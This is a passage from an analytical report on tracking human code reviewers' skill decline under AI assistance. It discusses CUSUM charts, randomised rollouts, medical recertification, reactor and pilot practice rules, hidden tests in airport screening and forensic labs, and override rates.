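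The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the simpler chart with a CUSUM that detects both rises and falls and has a threshold of 5. The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 results, compared with about 44 for the simpler chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The simpler chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so it makes sense to run both. After retraining its reviewers, the company can restart the CUSUM's total at half the threshold instead of zero. If the training didn't work, the chart will then signal after about 6 results instead of 10, and false alarms will be only slightly more frequent.

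All of this assumes that the company knows its baseline. If it estimates the baseline by averaging only four months, the standard error is 0.10. A baseline that is 0.10 too high makes every later month look half a standard deviation worse than it is. With a threshold of 3, a false alarm would then come after about 17 months on average instead of 118.

Hospitals often use CUSUM charts to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which describes a version that updates after each operation. A CUSUM chart could also be used to detect a fall in one reviewer's catch rate on faulty cases from 80% to 70%. Each miss would add ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, to the total, and each catch would subtract 0.13, so about three catches cancel one miss. The total stays near zero for a reviewer who catches 80% of faults and drifts upwards for one who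 catches 70%. This chart ignores false alarms, so it would also signal if a reviewer had only started requiring more evidence before reporting a fault.

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to births and found 27 babies in poor condition in a year, ten more than expected. It cautions that a signal shows a change in the rate of an outcome, not necessarily worse performance, and that any investigation should begin by checking the data. At the example company, that means checking the reference answers and the mix of cases before questioning the reviewers. The mix also matters for the chart's settings, because Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that the number of false alarms depended on the patients' average risk.

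### When the team changes

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* suggests using a CUSUM chart to decide whether a change of personnel has lowered the quality of a hospital's care. A chart of the team's average can show that quality fell around the time of the change, but not whether staff members got worse or were replaced by weaker ones.

Suppose eight of the company's 24 reviewers leave during the year and eight recruits replace them. The table shows the average share of faults that each group catches, with false alarms unchanged.

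| | 16 stayers | 8 leavers | 8 newcomers | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 78% | 84% | | 80% |
| Year 2, with weaker recruits | 78% | | 69% | 75% |
| Year 2, with stronger recruits | 75% | | 90% | 80% |

With the weaker recruits, the team's average falls by five points although nobody's ability has changed. With the stronger recruits, the average holds steady although the stayers have lost three points. When the size of the team is constant, the change in its average is

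(share who stay × stayers' change) + (share replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)).

With the stronger recruits, this is ⅔ × (−3) + ⅓ × (90 − 84), or −2 + 2 = 0.

The company should therefore track results over time for stayers, leavers and newcomers separately, as well as the team's average. If the stayers' results fall, they need more practice, but if the newcomers' results are weak, the company needs better recruitment or training.

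The results of reviewers who stay will understate a loss of skill if those who are losing skill tend to quit or move to other work. The company can reduce this problem by testing people shortly before they leave and keeping all their earlier results.

Removing the lowest scorers has the opposite effect. Some of them were unlucky, so the reviewers who stay were, on average, lucky on that test. Their average will probably fall next time even if their ability is unchanged. If reviewers' true d' values have a spread of 0.3 and the company replaces the bottom quarter after one test, the remaining reviewers' average d' will fall by about 0.06 through luck alone.

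The company needs to compare newcomers with earlier recruits at the same stage in the job, but the comparison is imprecise because the groups are small. With eight recruits in each of two years and the same spread of ability, the company could reliably detect a difference in d' between the two intakes only if it were about 0.5 or more.

### How much skill survives

A stayer's score reflects both what the reviewer has forgotten and what recent practice has added. Gan and Gan propose separating the two. They measure skill, *y*, as a person's unaided d'² minus the d'² of people without training in the task. From one period to the next,

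next *y* = *q* × current *y* + what practice and training add.

The survival rate *q* is the share of skill that would remain after a given period without practice or training. For a reviewer with a d' of 2.12 and an untrained baseline of 0.25, the skill measure *y* is about 4.3. If *q* is 0.85 over half a year, about 3.6 would remain, so practice and training must add about 0.6 in that time to keep the reviewer's skill steady. An organisation also needs *q* to work out how much skill to hold in reserve.

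To estimate *q*, the company records each reviewer's practice and training, then fits a regression that predicts the latest *y* from the previous *y* and those records. The coefficient on the previous *y* estimates *q*, and the other coefficients estimate how much skill each hour of practice or training adds. If the tests are two periods apart, the coefficient on the previous *y* estimates *q*² instead, so a coefficient of 0.72 over a year would mean a *q* of about 0.85 over half a year.

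The records must show what people did. After America's aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. Useful records for reviewers would include how many changes they checked before seeing the tool's output.

Measurement error makes *q* look too low, because luck on the first test does not carry over to the second. Suppose reviewers' true d' values have a spread of 0.3 and the test measures each with a standard error of 0.22. Then only about 64% of the variation in measured skill is real, and a true survival rate of 0.85 would appear as about 0.55. The company would conclude that people lose nearly half their skill every six months.

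Gan and Gan correct this by splitting the first test into two halves, A and B, and scoring each separately. Leaving practice aside for simplicity, the corrected estimate is

*q* = covariance of the later score with A / covariance of B with A.

Covariance measures how much two scores vary together. Luck on half A is unrelated to luck on half B, so the two halves vary together only because of real differences in skill. With the figures above, the covariance of half B with half A is about 1.62, and the covariance of the later score with half A is about 1.38. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.85.

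The correction fails if something other than skill affects both halves. A reviewer who was ill on the day of the test would do badly on both A and B, and an analyst using the method would mistake the illness for low skill. Taking the halves on different days would help.

Practice records can also be misleading, because people don't practise at random. If the company sends its weakest reviewers for extra training just as their skills are slipping, training may look harmful in the regression. The most reliable way to measure the effect of training is to choose at random who gets it first.

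A company with 24 reviewers also has too few people to estimate *q* well from one pair of tests. With the figures above, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.3, so a result of 0.85 would rule out very little. Gan and Gan recommend longer intervals between tests, more cases, or pooling results across people. In their illustration, people lose 0.37 of d'² per period, but a 200-case test measures one person's d'² with a standard error of about 0.8. Even averaging the change across 24 people would detect a loss that large only about one time in three.

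### A staggered, randomised rollout

None of these methods can establish that an AI tool caused a decline. After a company introduces a tool, reviewers' scores may fall because workloads rose in the same months, as they did at the Polish colonoscopy centres, or because the latest test was harder.

Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to teams in a random order, called a stepped-wedge design. Everyone takes an unaided test before the rollout and at regular intervals afterwards. Every team eventually gets the tool, but during the rollout some teams have it and others don't. The researchers also track how much each team practises and relies on the tool.

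Suppose the example company has six teams of four and gives a new tool to two of them every six months. After the first six months, average d' has fallen by 0.30 in the two teams with the tool and by 0.10 in the four without it. A before-and-after comparison of the first two teams would put the tool's effect at the full 0.30. The randomised comparison puts it at 0.20, because whatever lowered the other teams' scores probably affected these two as well. If all the teams take the same test version in the same week, errors in linking one version to another also cancel out.

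Because teams start using the tool at different times, the design can also show whether the loss grows with longer use. The analysis has to adjust for calendar date, because a growing share of teams has the tool as the rollout proceeds, and any general trend could otherwise look like an effect of the tool.

Gan and Gan suggest randomly choosing a second time, to decide which teams receive training to replace the practice they have lost. If trained teams keep their skill and untrained ones don't, lost practice is a likely cause of the decline and training can prevent it. People can learn different amounts from the same hours of training, so the researchers would have to measure how much each person learned. If ability stays stable even though practice falls, skill in that task may fade slowly.

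Random assignment would show the company that the tool caused a fall in unaided scores, but not whether people had lost skill or were trying less hard. Gan and Gan expect the rollout to separate those two explanations as well, but the company would need other evidence for that, such as the time people spent on each case.

Reviewers still waiting for the tool may also borrow it or learn from colleagues who have it. Gan and Gan would therefore assign whole groups of connected teams together, which leaves fewer units to compare. Even without that restriction, the example company is too small, because it would be comparing only 8 reviewers with 16 others until the last two teams get the tool. If people's true changes have a spread of 0.3, the company could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or more in d', equivalent to a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 64%. Repeated tests would help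 it detect smaller effects, but several companies would probably have to run the rollout together.

The comparison with teams that don't have the tool ends when the last team gets it, so an 18-month rollout can't directly measure a loss that takes five years to appear. If everyone already uses the tool, no such comparison is possible. The company could instead randomise the order in which teams get a remedy, such as a weekly session of reviewing without the tool, and see whether their unaided scores decline less than those of the teams still waiting.

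## How licensing and recertification bodies track competence

Some professions have long checked whether experienced people are still competent. American medical boards do so mainly by testing what doctors know, while the rules for American reactor operators and airline pilots also require recent practice. A company can borrow from both approaches, but the medical boards test thousands of doctors and are independent of the hospitals that employ them.

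### From lifetime certificates to quarterly questions

American doctors need a state licence to practise. Board certification in a specialty is separate and voluntary in principle, although many hospitals require it. The 24 certifying boards belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). According to ABMS (2024), the first certification programme began in 1916, and certificates originally lasted for life. In the late 1960s, family medicine's board introduced certificates that expired.

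The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) first tried voluntary recertification. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* reports that fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took part. The board later made recertification compulsory every ten years for doctors who qualified from 1990 onwards. By the mid-2000s, no board issued lifetime certificates.

In a review of research on self-assessment, Fraundorf and colleagues report that doctors' opinions of their own ability predict their measured performance only weakly to moderately, and that the poorest performers tend to judge themselves least accurately. This weakens the case for letting doctors decide for themselves what to study, as some doctors' organisations would prefer. Doctors often don't find out that they were wrong, because a patient they misdiagnosed may recover anyway or go elsewhere. Reviewers who approve a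 faulty change may never hear about it either, so asking them whether their skills have slipped can't replace testing them.

Many doctors found the ten-yearly exam costly and unrelated to their work, while others thought ten years was too long to wait before identifying someone who had fallen behind. In 2014, the American Board of Anesthesiology began piloting *longitudinal assessment*, which spreads testing over years instead of relying on one exam. Doctors in the pilot received a few questions at a time, with explanations of the answers. By 2023, all 24 boards offered an alternative to the ten-yearly exam, and 18 offered longitudinal assessment, either alongside the exam or in place of it.

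### Two programmes in operation

Family medicine's board launched its online programme in 2019, and 71% of eligible doctors joined, according to O'Neill and colleagues. A doctor who answers every question on time finishes in three years and spends at most 25 hours on the questions. Doctors learn immediately whether each answer was right, but they get no overall score until their second year. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the questions cover the same topics in the same proportions as the one-day exam.

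Internal medicine's programme started in 2022 and is similar, with the details set out in ABIM's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment*.

| | Family medicine | Internal medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per quarter | 25 | 30 |
| Full programme | 300 questions in up to four years | 600 questions in five years |
| Time per question | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 30 spare minutes a year |
| Questions a doctor skips | Count as wrong if still unanswered at the end | Up to 100 don't count |
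| Pass or fail | After 300 questions | After five years |

Internal medicine doctors take less than two minutes per question on average. From the second year, a quarterly report compares their score with the passing score and with other doctors' results. Those who fail after five years stay certified for one more year, during which they must pass the traditional exam. The programme needs many more questions than that exam. ABIM doesn't offer the programme in four small specialties, such as transplant hepatology, because too few doctors maintain certificates in them.

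Both programmes check whether a doctor's overall score is high enough, but that score can hide a decline. A family doctor who answers 80% of questions correctly in the first year, 70% in the second and 60% in the third finishes with the same overall score as one who answers 70% correctly every year. Comparing one year with another would reveal the decline only roughly, because with 100 questions a year and about 70% correct answers, the margin of error on the change is about 13 percentage points either way.

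While answering assessment questions, internal medicine doctors may consult anything they would use in practice except another person. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes AI tools. ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026) adds that copying a whole question and its answer choices into an AI tool breaks the rules. ABIM looks for suspicious answer patterns and for questions that have appeared in AI tools or online forums. It has suspended a small number of participants and barred an even smaller number from the programme.

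A doctor can still describe the problem to an AI in their own words, so the score may partly reflect the AI's knowledge. That may suit a board whose doctors can use AI at work, but it makes the programme a poor measure of what they can do without AI. A company that copied this open-book format would still need a separate test without AI.

### Testing to decide and testing to teach

As more boards adopted longitudinal assessment, their programmes came to differ widely. Measurement specialists from the boards wrote common guidelines in 2021 and 2022, published in August 2025 as *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification*. The specialists relied on established testing standards where these applied and on expert judgement elsewhere.

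The guidelines acknowledge a conflict between using a test to decide whether someone stays certified and using it to teach. A certification test should give everyone the same time and resources, keep its questions secret and measure consistently. A teaching test works better if people can take it anywhere, see the correct answers and get some questions again. Some of these features are incompatible, so the guidelines recommend that each board state its test's purpose and justify the design on that basis.

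Boards have some evidence that their programmes teach. Gray and colleagues surveyed 1,649 endocrinologists (hormone specialists) who were taking the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) assessment, and 95% of the 1,015 who replied said they had learned something while answering questions. Among those who had seen a progress report, 77% of the lowest-scoring quarter said it had prompted them to study, compared with 60% of the highest-scoring quarter. About half of all practising respondents said they had changed their patient care or planned to. The results are self-reported, and six of the seven researchers work for ABIM. The researchers also warn that an open-book test might let doctors do well without learning the material.

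The guidelines list a reliability of at least 0.80 as a best practice for programmes that make pass-or-fail decisions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Family medicine's one-day exam, which has 260 scored questions, typically reaches about 0.94. The example company's 200-case test reached only about 0.64, so it would need more than twice as many cases to reach 0.80.

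Even 0.80 says little about how well a test measures change. Suppose two yearly tests each have a reliability of 0.80 and spread people out equally, and people's scores on the two correlate at 0.70. The reliability of the change in their scores is then

(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33.

Only a third of the variation in reviewers' measured changes would reflect real differences in how much they had changed. The company could rank them fairly well each year and still know little about which ones were declining.

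The guidelines also list 32 security measures, which the specialists rated for effectiveness, ease, cost and effect on users. They gave the highest effectiveness rating to a committee with the power to investigate leaks and act on them. The cheapest and easiest measures include shuffling the questions, limiting the time for each, and monitoring how often each one appears and whether its difficulty changes. A small company can do nearly all of this, but it has too few reviewers to track the difficulty of individual cases.

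### Test scores and patients' outcomes

To justify their tests, boards need evidence that doctors who score well also treat patients well. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that looked for this link among more than 4,000 hospitalists, doctors who care for patients in hospital. The researchers compared the doctors' scores from their first year of longitudinal assessment with the outcomes of over 260,000 hospital stays in the two years before they joined the assessment. All the patients were at least 66 and had Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital to allow for differences between hospitals.

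Patients of doctors in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.7). Since the relative difference was 7.8%, the rate must have been about 52.5 per 1,000 in the bottom quarter and 48.5 in the top. Patients of doctors in the top quarter also had 3.1 fewer readmissions per 1,000 within seven days. Deaths within 30 days showed a similar pattern, but readmissions within 30 days, length of stay and the number of consultations did not.

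The two middle quarters did almost as well as the top one, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. The score may therefore identify a weaker group but be of little use for telling the rest apart, although the intervals are wide enough that a gradual trend is also possible.

Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* attacks the study mainly because the researchers measured outcomes before the test. That would be a fatal flaw if the researchers had claimed that taking the test improves care. It matters less for judging whether the score reflects a doctor's ability, because medical knowledge probably doesn't change much in two years. But the study doesn't show whether a score predicts how a doctor will perform later.

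One would expect a hospitalist's effect on mortality to be small, since so much else affects whether a patient dies. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%. So a difference of 0.4 percentage points isn't necessarily noise, although the critique also argues that it must be. Better reasons for caution are that the interval nearly reaches zero and that other reasonable analyses might have given a different answer. The doctors had also volunteered for this form of assessment, and three of the four researchers worked for ABIM. Comparisons between doctors in the same hospital could still be biased if sicker patients tend to go to particular doctors there.

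An earlier study makes a chance result less likely. Healio's *'That criticism was justified'* (2024) reports that it covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists and 455,120 hospital stays. Doctors who scored in the top quarter on their first certification exam had 8% lower seven-day mortality than those in the bottom quarter (interval 3.1% to 13%). Ratings of the same doctors' progress during training showed no such association, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*. Companies should therefore be wary of relying on managers' ratings instead of tests.

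These associations support using test scores to infer performance at work, but they don't show that requiring the test improves care. More direct comparisons have mixed results. NBPAS's *Association between physician time unlimited vs time limited internal medicine board certification* describes a study of 105 primary care doctors that found no difference on ten measures of care between those with lifetime certificates and those who had to recertify. Only 34 had lifetime certificates, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. ABMS describes another study, in which care from doctors who took part in recertification cost about 2.5% less and did not differ in quality. A randomised trial would provide better evidence, and critics have long asked for one.

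The associations also don't show that a doctor's patients start to do worse when that doctor's score falls. A company tracking decline in its reviewers depends on this link, but it would struggle to show even that reviewers with higher scores do better work. Its 24 reviewers together encounter about 120 unflagged serious errors a year. If it compared the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half after a year, it could reliably detect a difference in the share of errors caught only if that difference was about 25 percentage points or more and every missed error was eventually found.

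### Burden and relevance

ABMS summarises a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 doctors in which only 24% said recertification activities were relevant to their patients, and 14% said they were worth the time and effort. In 2024, Steven Schmitt, president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, told Healio that its members spent 25 to 62 hours a year on licensing and on recertifying in both internal medicine and infectious diseases. Maintaining the two certificates cost them about $3,400 to $4,100 over ten years. Their biggest complaint was that much of what they had to study was irrelevant to their patients.

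ABIM's president, Furman McDonald, conceded that much of the past criticism was justified. The board had dropped its requirement that doctors assess their own practice, involved more practising doctors in designing its tests, and introduced the longitudinal programme, which about 80% of those taking an assessment now choose. The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), a rival certifier that relies on continuing education instead of exams, replied that doctors who would otherwise lose their certification have no real choice. It also objected that AI can now answer open-book multiple-choice questions.

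Doctors seem to prefer longitudinal testing to the older single exam. In a survey of 4,016 paediatricians that ABMS cites, 93% were satisfied with the longitudinal format compared with a single exam, and 88% reported less anxiety. Physician assistants have a similar choice, and 77.6% of 80,553 chose the longitudinal version, according to *Factors associated with PAs' choice of the traditional PANRE over the PANRE-LA*. Their choice was almost unrelated to their previous exam results, so weaker candidates don't appear to be choosing the format for an easier pass.

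Some boards now let doctors tailor part of the test. The guidelines support this but recommend that some of the test cover core knowledge that everyone in the specialty needs. For example, an eye doctor who treats only children might skip questions on certain kinds of adult surgery, but not on the basics of the field. The example company could likewise give all its reviewers a common set of cases and add some from each person's area. It should use only the common set to compare reviewers.

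The company's test would be a much heavier burden than the boards' programmes. Two sessions a year of 200 cases, at 20 minutes per case, take 133 hours, more than twice the highest figure Schmitt gave. The company pays for this time, but it is about 7% of a working year.

If the company mainly wants team results, each reviewer could judge a random 50 of the 200 cases in each session, so that about six people judge each case. That would cut the time to 33 hours a year, but individual results would become too imprecise to use. When the two versions share no cases, the standard error of the team's average change in d' would rise only from about 0.12 to 0.16, because much of the uncertainty already came from the limited number of cases.

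### Rules that require practice

A medical board can certify a doctor's knowledge without recording how often the doctor uses it. Gan and Gan describe American rules for reactor operators that cover both practice and testing. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Each year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies in training, on a simulator where necessary.

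Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This rule ensures some recent practice, but it doesn't measure how much of the rest of each flight they fly by hand.

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, cited an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights, because continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual flying skills. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

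A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no process for ensuring that pilots who had learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying manually. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could hardly tell whether encouraging them to do so had changed anything.

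A software company can avoid this mistake more easily than an airline regulator, because its review system can log whether someone reached a verdict before seeing the tool's output. But Gan and Gan warn that counting clicks or hours of training doesn't establish that people have learned anything. So the company would need to check the results of the unaided reviews as well as count them.

It would also have to consider what reviewers practise. If they judged 10 of their 50 weekly changes without the tool, those changes would contain only about ten serious errors a year, so reviewers would mostly practise approving sound work. Retired test cases could give them more practice at finding faults, much as simulators let reactor operators practise emergencies they seldom or never meet on shift.

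The reactor rule on supervised return is also worth copying. A reviewer who has spent six months on other work could review alongside an experienced colleague for a week before approving changes alone. The colleague must have kept up the skill, though, or the returning reviewer will learn to depend on the tool as the colleague does.

### What a company would have to replace

The boards' blueprints, secure question pools and testing in small instalments suit a small organisation, as do the practice records that reactor operators' licences depend on. Most of the boards' statistical methods need many people to answer each question, so the company will have to rely on randomly split test versions and team averages instead.

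Medical test writers also have more time before their questions go out of date. Endocrinology treatment has changed in major ways over the past decade, but a question about an established treatment can stay valid for years. If a new guideline leaves a question without a single best answer, ABIM stops counting that question. The example company's AI may change several times in one year, so experts should recheck the current cases before every session.

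The company must also find a substitute for an outside examiner. A certifying board doesn't run the hospital that relies on its certificates, so it has less reason to pass a weak doctor to keep a ward staffed. In the example company, the manager who reports on the reviewers' skills may also have chosen the AI tool or promised that it would save money. That manager could make results look better by choosing easier cases or by discarding the reference answers for cases that most reviewers got wrong.

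Independence from employers doesn't remove every conflict of interest, as the criticism of ABIM's research on its own test shows. The company could have an outside firm keep the reference answers, score the verdicts and report directly to the board of directors. If that costs too much, two companies could mark each other's tests, provided they can share code safely. At the least, the company should settle the cases and scoring rules before each session, and have someone outside the reviewing department approve any later change.

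## Testing reviewers during their ordinary work

A reviewer may do better on a formal test than in ordinary work, because people concentrate more when they know someone is checking. A company can measure ordinary work more directly by hiding known errors in it. Airports and forensic laboratories have done this for years, and their experience suggests that hidden tests can measure a whole team's performance fairly quickly but take a long time to produce a reliable score for one person.

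### Declared and hidden tests

Accredited forensic laboratories must test their analysts' proficiency, but analysts can usually recognise a test by its packaging and paperwork. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study that sent laboratories both declared tests and samples disguised as routine work. Laboratories made both false positive and false negative errors more often on the disguised samples.

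To run a hidden test, the example company would take a change that experts have verified, seed it with an error, and submit it to the review queue with the usual description. The queue assigns the change to a reviewer at random. Before submitting the change, testers should run the company's checking tool on it and mainly use errors that the tool doesn't flag, since only reviewers can catch those.

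The system records the reviewer's verdict, the reason for it and the time taken. The reason matters because a reviewer who rejects the change over its formatting hasn't caught the error. The release system must block the change whatever the verdict, using a list that only the testers can see. The block should also keep the change away from the coding AI, which might otherwise copy the error into new work. The testers log the type of error, the result and the tool's version, and leave the change out of the company's statistics on real errors.

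### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Many airports now use threat image projection, in which software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, report that airports typically add these images to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If so, the software removes the image and the screener examines the bag again. According to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*, psychologists were already discussing similar methods for radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

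Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew that fictional threats would appear, but not in which bags. To estimate reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% of threats on average. Over the whole study, an average of 125 threats per screener was needed for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. For decisions about individuals, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, as the medical boards' guidelines do.

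The number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. Screeners were catching more of the threats by then, so their scores were bunched near the top and harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found a similar problem with hand luggage. Screeners caught nearly all the threats, and even after seven months their scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33. For checked luggage, where the images were harder, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. Half of the test images of checked luggage showed harmless bags, so the researchers could also measure false alarms.

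The European airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the fictional ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that about a third of fictional threats looked unrealistic, so some may have been too easy to recognise. The scores are therefore better for comparing people, or following them over time, than for predicting what share of real threats they will catch.

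### Fake cases in a Houston laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has hidden fake cases among real ones since 2015. Hundl and colleagues explain how a separate quality division invents a suspect, prepares evidence with a known answer, and submits it through the police property room. The division aims to make fake cases about 5% of each section's caseload. It keeps fake fingerprints out of state and national databases. If a request carries a real police officer's name, the division tells that officer, in case an analyst calls with questions.

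By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 fake cases and recognised 51 of them as fake. The clues included suspiciously neat handwriting on forms and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a fake, charges them $1 for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons to make its fakes more convincing. Code reviewers might recognise a test because the change has no history of discussion, so the company should ask them to report suspected tests and should analyse those results separately.

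Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. This result is reassuring about the laboratory, but a test that nobody fails is a poor way to detect early decline. The fake cases were more useful for finding weak procedures. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added another check. A declared test that began at the analyst's desk would probably have missed this weakness.

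A lenient definition of success can also hide a decline in skill. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 fake cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never gave a wrong answer, but in about 40% of comparisons they answered "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepts when the evidence is poor. If the example company likewise accepted "unsure", its reviewers could lose skill without failing a test, so it should track how often they give that answer.

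Those 51 cases took five and a half years and involved 11 examiners, an average of fewer than five cases each. Two examiners had to agree on every result, so the cases tested the laboratory's process more than any individual. The *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) describes the programme as a check on the entire system, used alongside declared proficiency tests.

Hidden testing on this scale takes a lot of work. The programme submitted 4,078 fake cases in ten years, and staff spent roughly 5,000 hours preparing the evidence, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). That is a little over an hour per case, not counting the time to submit and track it. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

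### The prevalence effect

Reviewers may miss more errors at work than on a test, even if they try equally hard in both, because errors are rarer at work. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched simulated baggage images for targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their miss rate quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

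Later experiments found the same pattern and suggest some reasons for it. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, report that people searching for rare targets decide more quickly that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. None of these experiments involved code, and someone who spends 20 minutes reviewing a software change may behave differently from someone who searches an image for a few seconds.

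If the effect occurs in code review, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can't predict how many errors a reviewer will miss when 1 change in 50 is faulty. On the test, a reviewer who catches 80% of faulty cases and flags 10% of sound ones is correct in eight of every nine flags. At work, the same behaviour would produce about six false alarms for every fault caught, so the reviewer may start to require more evidence before flagging a change.

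They needn't change by the same amount. With sensitivity (d') still at 2.12, one reviewer might flag 5.5% of sound changes and miss 30% of faulty ones, while the other flags 0.9% and misses 60%. Their test results were identical, so no formula based on those results could predict both miss rates. The company also can't easily make faulty cases as rare in the formal test as they are on the job. At 1 faulty case in 50, a test with 100 faulty cases would need 5,000 cases, or nearly 1,700 hours of reviewing.

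Hidden tests are much closer to normal conditions, but they also make errors more common. One hidden error a week would raise the number of unflagged serious errors a reviewer sees from about five a year to about 55. This may make reviewers more alert, which is useful while the programme lasts, but their results could then overstate how many errors they would catch without the tests.

The company shouldn't count on this extra alertness. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

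*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that when people search for two kinds of target, they also miss the rarer kind more often. If the company hides only security faults, reviewers may get better at noticing those but not at noticing lost data. The hidden errors should therefore cover every type in the test's blueprint.

### How long hidden testing takes

The table shows how long it would take to collect results on 100 hidden errors if each reviewer handles 50 changes a week, ignoring holidays.

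| Hidden errors per reviewer | Share of the reviewer's work | Time for one reviewer to see 100 | Time for the team of 24 to see 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 0.5% | More than 8 years | About 4 months |
| One a week | 2% | About 2 years | About 4 weeks |
| Two a week | 4% | About 1 year | About 2 weeks |

One planted error a week is probably tolerable, since it takes each reviewer about 20 minutes and is within the range that airports use. But a score that takes two years to collect averages the reviewer's earlier and later performance, so it can't promptly show that someone is getting worse. If the company needs a reliability of 0.8 and its reviewers vary as much as the airport's screeners did, it would need about 214 errors per person, which would take about four years at that rate.

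The company can measure false alarms much faster, because ordinary work supplies about 49 sound changes a week. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and flags 10% of sound changes. With 100 hidden errors and two years of ordinary work, the standard error of d' would be about 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the formal test. Someone has to check whether each flag was right, but the company should be doing that anyway.

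One hidden error per reviewer per week gives about 312 results a quarter for the whole team. If the team catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, provided that each result comes from a different error. Preparing 24 different errors a week, at half a day each, would take more than two people working full time. Testing each reviewer once a month instead reduces the work to about 12 days a month but increases the quarterly margin of error to about nine points. A company this size might reasonably choose the monthly rate, use hidden tests only for team results, and rely on formal tests for individuals.

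### Override rate, review time and agreement

The review system can also record how often reviewers reject the AI's work, how long they take, and whether two reviewers agree. These measures take almost no effort to collect, but each can change for reasons unrelated to reviewers' ability.

The *override rate* is the share of the AI's changes that reviewers reject. Suppose it falls from 3.6% to 2.8%. The table shows three possible explanations, using figures for 1,000 changes.

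| | Faulty changes | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | Override rate | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 16 | 20 | 3.6% | 4 |
| Better AI | 10 | 8 | 20 | 2.8% | 2 |
| Weaker reviewers | 20 | 8 | 20 | 2.8% | 12 |
| Fewer false alarms | 20 | 16 | 12 | 2.8% | 4 |

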